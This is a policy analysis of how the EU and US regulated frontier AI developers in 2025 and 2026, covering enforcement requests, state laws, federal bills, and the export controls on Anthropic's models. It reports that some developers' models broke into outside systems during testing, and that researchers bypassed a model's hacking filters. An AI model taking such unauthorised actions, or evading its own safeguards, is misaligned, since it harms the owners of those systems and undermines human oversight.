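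The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the office's approach "very cooperative" until then. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) that more than 30 companies received requests.

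The questions covered cybersecurity as well as safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers did not receive a request because they were already in close dialogue with the office. Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of sparing firms that cooperate, but outsiders can't tell whether those developers had answered the difficult questions.

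The office then became tougher with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside systems during tests. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to get their house in order and mentioned the power to recall models. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the office had questioned both companies about these incidents. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

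On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the office might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the report, describes these as the first cases under the rules for general-purpose models. The office has moved from talks to requests, and may soon move to formal cases, within about five months of gaining its powers.

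The cases concern misbehaving models, not stolen ones, and it is unclear how far the law covers them. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This could give the companies a defence, and lawyers already dispute whether the Act applies. The exemption also matters for theft, because a developer's most valuable model may be unreleased. Signatories promise to secure a model throughout its life, including during development, but the Commission may struggle to enforce that promise if the company never sells the model in Europe.

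Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. But the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that went on sale before August 2025 into compliance. These include Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released under its stricter security standard.

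### Inspecting a data centre in Texas

The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, but the Act doesn't give its staff the power to enter a frontier developer's premises. Even if it did, European officials could not enter a data centre in Texas without the consent of the company or the American government. Online access to a model shows what it can do, but very little about who could copy it.

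The AI Office therefore has to judge security mostly from paperwork, which proved unreliable with American defence contractors. Signatories can also redact a model report where national security law requires it. If the US government classified the defences it helped developers build at SL4 and SL5, the AI Office would know least about the most important protections.

The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug plants abroad and can block imports from a plant that refuses. The Commission could similarly use access to the European market to press a developer to commission an independent security test and share the results. It would need people who can judge those results. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose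 models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe.

The office can also learn from insiders through a confidential whistleblower tool it opened in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the tool as open to people who work with providers. An engineer in California could use it to report that a promised control doesn't exist, without any official having to travel there, but might reasonably wonder how well European law would protect someone employed in California.

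A recall, the harshest sanction, is poorly suited to weight theft. It would stop sales in Europe, but the weights would remain in the United States, as easy to steal as before. It would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model. The American government might retaliate, since President Trump threatened in 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A developer could reasonably conclude that the worst it faces is a fine.

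### Too weak or too heavy?

In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the draft Code made the assessment of some serious risks optional. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, later complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). OpenAI had promised to report serious breaches involving its models within five days. A report to the AI Office might have been confidential, so Benifei's complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to send one.

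Others found the rules too burdensome. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. Mistral still signed the Code that month. During the drafting, companies had also pressed for security rules that were less prescriptive and focused more on outcomes, and the option to replace listed safeguards partly met this demand.

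Critics who want stronger weight security have a better case than those who complain about the burden. Multi-factor login, encryption and background checks are ordinary precautions for a company with a valuable secret, and the Code doesn't explicitly require developers to stop attacks by other states, which worry governments most. But in 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible, and a legal duty that no developer could meet would probably go unenforced or keep models out of Europe. The drafters' choice of roughly SL3 was reasonable for 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

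The minimum will need to rise as attackers improve, and the Code makes this awkward. The preamble to the third draft noted that signatories would have to sign any update, so a company could decline a tougher version. The Commission could then argue that "adequate" security under the Act now means more than it did in 2025, citing the American agencies' warnings as evidence that developers should expect attacks from states. This argument would test the law behind the Code more directly than any case so far.

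The arrangement is clearly co-regulation, and its legal backstop is strong in some cases. A developer that refused to answer questions or hid a known theft would risk a large fine, whether or not it had signed the Code. The backstop is much weaker against a developer that answers every question but sets itself a modest security goal, because the AI Office would have to show, without seeing the developer's defences, that the goal was inadequate.

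### What happened when a company left

In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed an earlier European code, the Code of Practice on Disinformation. It had no legal backing. Two years later the Commission found that companies applied the code unevenly and that outsiders lacked the data to check them. A stronger version followed in 2022, and the Commission planned to link it to a new law, the Digital Services Act.

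Twitter withdrew from the EU's disinformation code in May 2023, a few months before the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. Early in 2025, as the Commission prepared to bring the code under that law, Google dropped its commitments on fact-checking. Both companies cut back their commitments just as these were about to matter more, much as Anthropic loosened commitments that were about to become burdensome. The AI Code carries the same risk, since a developer can stop following it without breaking any rule in the AI Act.

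The law still applied to Twitter, now called X, after it left the code. The Commission opened a case in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. The fine concerned misleading account badges, a poor advertisement archive and researchers' access to data, all of which the statute covered directly. The Commission was still investigating how X dealt with disinformation, where the legal duty was vaguer and the code had supplied much of the detail.

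The duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity is similarly vague, so the Commission would probably find it easier to fine a developer that left the AI Code for withholding documents than for guarding its weights badly. Security is less politically contentious than speech, which should make enforcement easier. But if a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long as the one against X, the Commission would not issue a fine until early 2029.

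## How credible has the threat of binding US rules been since 2025?

A developer deciding whether to pay for a voluntary security measure has to guess what the government will do if it refuses. It has little to fear unless officials have both the legal power to impose a rule and the political will to use it. It also needs to know roughly what would make them act, so that it can tell which conduct to avoid. And the threat has to outlast elections, because a company that expects a friendlier government in two years can wait. American AI policy has rarely combined legal power, political will, clear triggers and durability.

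### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI is the closest the US has come to a federal rule on weight security. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than a set amount of computing power had to tell the Commerce Department who held the weights and how it protected them. The order did not require companies to improve their security, but officials would have learned which companies had weak protections.

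In September 2024 the department proposed making these reports quarterly. It had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had a real legal basis and imposed a fairly clear duty, but a new president could revoke it. Trump's party had promised during the campaign to repeal it, so the threat was probably weaker in 2024 than it looked.

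### The Senate protects state laws

With the order gone, the remaining threat came from the states, and some Republicans in Congress tried to remove that too. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee then made the moratorium a condition of money from a federal broadband programme, to get round a rule that keeps unrelated policy out of budget bills. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium.

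The vote showed that Congress would not block state AI laws without replacing them. It didn't show that senators wanted to regulate frontier developers. Many objected to the moratorium because it would have blocked state laws that protect children or musicians. Some developers disliked the moratorium too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

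### The order of December 2025

Trump then tried to do by executive order what Congress had refused to do by law. The order of 11 December 2025 gave instructions to several parts of the government, which Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) set out in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
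- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and had to withhold some broadband money from the states responsible.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when its law overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers.
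- White House advisers had to draft a law to preempt state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. They had to leave alone some subjects, including child safety.

Most of these instructions had weak legal foundations. A president can't cancel a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and on withholding federal money. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that legal experts doubted both. The main argument for suing was that the Constitution prevents states from unduly burdening trade between them. Jed Stiglitz, who directs a centre on law and AI at Cornell University, replied that this doctrine mainly concerns laws that favour a state's own companies, and that such favouritism is hard to see in a safety law. The Supreme Court had made such challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, though nearly all the farms were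 in other states. The funding threat was doubtful because Congress, not the president, decides what conditions come with federal money, and it had just refused to attach this one.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was not deterred either and said he was confident that his state would win any lawsuit. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law little more than a week after the order, and Illinois adopted one in 2026.

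The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the frontier laws survived the year. In July, members of Congress were still drafting a clause to override the three states' laws, which would have been unnecessary if a court had already struck them down. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advised California on how to put its law into practice. The order did not stop the states whose laws matter most to frontier developers. It may have discouraged other states from legislating, though nobody can count bills that were never written.

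### What three states require

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable precautions against the theft of their most powerful models, including by state-backed hackers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced how later state bills shifted from liability towards transparency. They would make developers publish a document describing their defences, but would not require particular ones.

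Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. The company must follow its own framework and publish any significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

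Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act that brought it closer to California's law before she signed it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model, and Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the three laws as the country's leading frontier safety laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to make their main requirements federal.

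The three laws are durable. The next president can't revoke them, and repealing any of them would need a vote in a legislature that Democrats control. Their legal power is also fairly secure for now. But they are a much weaker threat to a developer with poor weight security, because none of them sets a minimum security standard, so a company that promises modest defences and delivers them has complied.

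Breaking a promise may cost a developer less than keeping it. In the earlier example, moving the weights to an isolated network cost $50 million. If a developer promised this in its framework and didn't do it, California could seek $1 million in penalties, or more if a court counted several violations. The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic publishes a compliance framework for California separately from its voluntary scaling policy, so the commitments the state can enforce need not be the company's most ambitious ones.

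The reporting duty is also narrow, since California's leaves out thefts that cause no death or injury. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, found that the draft's reporting duty did not depend on actual harm. Under the state laws, a foreign laboratory could copy a model and use it quietly for years without triggering a duty to report.

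States became the main source of statutory threat partly because nobody else was legislating. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that worried about overregulation and actively opposed the states' efforts. Two state legislatures can also reach nearly the whole American industry, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California and none can easily give up customers in New York.

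However, state officials are badly placed to go much further on weight security. They don't receive intelligence about the foreign services that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, and they have few people who could judge a defence against them. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and think California still needs better ways to check what companies tell it.

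### Washington changes its mind

For months before April 2026, the Trump administration dismissed national security concerns about AI and dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Federal officials became more interested that month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Trump signed an order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before 4 June, when Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft law called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

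The draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. In return, developers would have had federal duties to publish safety plans, report accidents and submit to audits by government-licensed private organisations. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have received $100 million a year instead of $15 million. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out that no agency could have stopped a release. Even so, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry complaints about aggressive audits, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements in general.

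Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which added a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The same day, Ted Lieu's office announced a bill from Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Lawmakers were reacting to models that had broken into other companies' systems. Weight theft had little to do with it, since a kill switch would have no effect on a stolen copy running in another country.

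Congressional interest in AI bills did not lead to floor votes. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own bill. Other senators wanted a kill switch or a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for any of these proposals.

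Developers meanwhile lobbied over the content of the rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Hashim advocates strong regulation, but the episode fits Glachant's model, in which companies lobby to weaken the law that threatens them. They may do so to lower a law's costs even if they sincerely want it passed.

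### Three bills for the next Congress

By December 2026, three proposals would have given the federal government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
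| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Revised version of the July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Power to block | Suspension of a dangerous model | No release without approval | Emergency halts, and refusal of a release |
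| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Only the FRONTIER Act has a long public record on weight security. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering how they protect weights from unauthorised transfer. These duties resemble those in California's law. But the Act would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days, including the part on weights. An official could therefore reject a modest promise, which no state official can do now.

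The July text also treats any unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone. The developer would have to report any such incident to the Under Secretary, so the government would hear about thefts that the state laws miss. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company was following its framework. The auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat.

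The penalties are more serious than the states'. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. A developer that promised the $50 million isolated network but didn't build it could owe as much as the network would have cost after fifty days, and $365 million after a year.

The power to suspend a model is less suited to dealing with theft. The Commerce Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers how a developer stores a model, so careless protection of a model that could help build a biological weapon might qualify. But an official would have to show that the danger was present or impending, and a badly configured server would seldom meet that test. If it did, the Secretary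 would have to list the conditions for lifting the order, which could include repairing the server. A court could review a final order, which would last 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

These details make the FRONTIER Act the clearest of the three about what would prompt the government to act. Its weak point is the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this complaint about the July bill, and the bill does introduce the Under Secretary in its list of definitions. Setting minimum requirements for weight security within 180 days would be hard for an established agency, let alone one that still had to hire its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about a related OpenAI plan, under which federal checks on models would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff to carry them out. Because there are about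 five frontier developers to watch, the institute thought government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, also lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Evaluators inside a company would have a better chance than a distant regulator of noticing who can reach the weights, although their main job would be to test models. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, but this probably would not cover a thief's deliberate misuse of a stolen model.

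Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on licensing. A developer could not release an advanced model without approval, much as a drug company can't sell a new medicine without it. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does informally. Licensing could help weight security because the regulator would review each new model before release and could ask about the developer's defences each time. It would give the regulator less leverage over models that the company never releases, whose weights may be the most worth stealing.

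The slow start is a problem for the threat's credibility. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the power to issue emergency halts would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, the main duties would begin in January 2029, when the next president takes office. Officials appointed by Trump would write many of the rules, and the next president's officials would decide whether to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act is faster on paper, requiring large developers to publish their frameworks within a year.

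### Can any of them pass?

Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes her plan for "constant oversight" of frontier models by government and independent experts.

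Controlling the agenda is not enough to pass a law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto any that pass. Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though the two are still talking.

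The disagreement over state law helps to explain this. The July bill would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Many Democrats would not accept that. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, which some supporters of a national standard won't accept. Adam Thierer, a prominent advocate of light regulation, argued in October that there could be no deal unless Cantwell took preemption seriously. The two parties may therefore fail to pass a bill even if they agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model.

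Republicans are divided on this point. Maloy of Utah praised the SAFE AI Act for letting her state set its own safeguards. A compromise might preempt state laws only where the federal rule is at least as strict, or only for a few years. It would probably also be less demanding than the December drafts.

### The case for one light national standard

The December 2025 order gave three main reasons for overriding the states: differing state rules are expensive to follow, some states may push their own values into models, and a state that regulates a national product governs people outside its borders. The administration added that the United States has to stay ahead of its rivals and so should have a "minimally burdensome" national standard. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the supporters' view that a single standard makes innovation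 easier.

This argument is stronger for weight security than for most AI policy. A company often keeps one set of weights in data centres across several states, and it can't sensibly protect them to a different standard in each. The federal government also has the intelligence needed to write a good standard. But the argument gives no reason for a uniform rule to be light. The present patchwork also puts little burden on developers, because the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are much alike.

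Critics mostly object to preempting state law without getting anything in return. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations asked Senate leaders for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, with states free to add to them. They argued that companies could not be trusted to write their own rules. The letter is advocacy, and it doesn't address the cost of complying with different additions in fifty states. The developers' record gives some support to its main argument about trust, since Anthropic twice loosened commitments just before they became burdensome.

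Preemption also affects voluntary cooperation directly, because if Congress replaced the state laws with only voluntary standards, it would remove the one statutory threat developers now face. The July FRONTIER Act would have been a much better exchange, with minimum requirements, daily fines and a federal regulator in return for a limited restriction on states. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, noted that states would generally have kept their powers over how people deploy and use AI.

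### How far the odds have moved

The threat of binding federal rules was weakest between January 2025 and April 2026. The administration had revoked the only federal reporting duty and wanted Congress to pass a law that would override state laws and burden developers as little as possible. The states moved the other way, and developers now face mild but definite legal duties that did not exist two years ago. Since the summer of 2026, a federal mandate has been more likely than at any time since the revocation, and each round of proposals has been stricter than the last.

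The chance that Congress enacts binding duties on frontier developers before January 2029 seems to be about one in three, since a law would need Republican votes and Trump's signature. Perhaps three in five such laws would require more for weight security than a published plan. That puts the chance of a security mandate this strong at about one in five, up from perhaps one in twenty at the start of 2025. These are guesses, and a serious theft or another dramatic incident could change them quickly.

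Even the higher figure, a one-in-five chance of a mandate, would justify only a modest effort. If the mandate would cost a developer $100 million, the expected cost is $20 million. If it would arrive two years from now and the developer values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, that falls to about $13 million. The isolated network in the earlier example needed $30 million of outside pressure, so a developer that considered only cost would still not build it.

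The threat of a law also encourages voluntary effort only if that effort makes the law less likely. So far, Congress has responded to how models behave rather than to model theft. A developer that wanted to avert a mandate in December 2026 would therefore do better to spend its money on stopping its models from getting into other people's computers than on guarding their weights.

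## Can executive pressure stand in for a legal mandate?

Congress gave the government no new power to block a dangerous AI model in 2026, yet in June the Trump administration kept two developers' best new models off the open market. It used an order for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI, and both companies complied. If a letter or phone call from an official can achieve this, developers might also keep their security promises without a statute.

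### From a voluntary framework to an order

An early draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given federal agencies 90 days with a powerful new model before its release. Technology executives and some of Trump's advisers objected, and Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May. The order he signed on 2 June allowed only 30 days, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework with the developers within 60 days. For a developer that takes part, it would work roughly like this:

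1. The NSA measures how well the model can hack, using a classified test, and its director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to any other outsider.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

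Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not define a trusted partner or set a date by which the public must get the model. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises the question of what happens if officials still object after 30 days. Formally, the developer could release the model anyway. CSIS expected little to change, because the leading developers already let the government's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models before release.

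That forecast looked wrong within ten days. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way round the filters, and the government learned of it. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

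Accounts differ on what led to the export controls. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials had given it no details and asked it to pull Fable within 90 minutes.

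They also disagree about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks thought it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It later tested several weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had every reason to play the flaw down, but the government has not published an assessment to compare them with.

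### A licence to answer questions

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without consulting the public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, later told a House committee that this letter had not gone through the interagency review that ordinary licence applications receive (S&P Global, 2026).

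The letter's legal basis was shaky. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but covered every foreign national and did not specify the military use at issue. It also cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. The user never sees the model weights or source code, and the Commerce Department's 2016 rules suggest that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a rival can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers.

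In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, especially for particular dangerous answers. But he noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

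On 26 June Commerce allowed a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or if circumstances changed.

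### OpenAI agrees to wait

OpenAI had meanwhile shown officials its next model, GPT-5.6. At their request, the company began with a limited release on 26 June to customers whose names it had given the government. The law firm Steptoe put the number at about 20 organisations and noted that there was no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

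CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the green light, and OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. A White House official objected to the description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. A week earlier, though, Lutnick had announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyse and approve" Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

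### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

By June the administration had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic for months. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it exclude a supplier whose products might expose military systems to sabotage.

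Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief that it sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also doubted that they feared sabotage, since the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos at the same time.

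In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the other designation, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk. This ruling conflicts less with Lin's than it seems to, because the law before Lin concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the one before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person".

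The Pentagon had a real concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it harder for other suppliers to know what they may ask for in a contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk. The immediate effect on business was narrower than the "supply chain risk" label suggests. According to *ICYMI*, a legal update on the case, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon.

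### Is it licensing?

For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models. Critics say that all the leading developers now need the administration's permission to release a model. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, because the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to the other developers. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved.

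Before the controls on Anthropic, Just Security offered a different reading of the order, as a bargain that could suit both the biggest developers and the White House. The developers would help write the rules, borrow the government's authority and gain a privileged position over smaller competitors. This helps explain why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the order, but it doesn't explain as well why he told staff later that month that a limited release was not his preferred long-term model.

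The administration replies that nothing obliged OpenAI to wait. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) offers some support for this. It quotes a source who said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. But by the time OpenAI agreed to the limited release, it had watched Commerce take a rival's product off the market. In July, when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's path.

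The system therefore worked like licensing for the most capable models that summer, whatever the administration called it. Unlike an ordinary licensing scheme, it had no published criteria, deadline or appeal. By August it had a written framework, but the administration kept it secret.

### The case for regulating by threat

Officials have long steered companies with warnings that carry no legal force. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defended the practice in *Agency Threats* (2011). An agency facing a new technology may write a rule too early and get the facts wrong, or wait while bad practices take hold. A warning letter, a speech or a private meeting lets it act at once and change its position easily. Wu thought formal rules suited an industry better once it had matured.

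A regulator's letter can change an industry's practices, but the effect can fade. In 2002, Federal Trade Commission staff wrote to search engine companies asking them to mark paid results clearly, and the companies largely did so. In 2013 the staff wrote again because the labels had become harder to notice.

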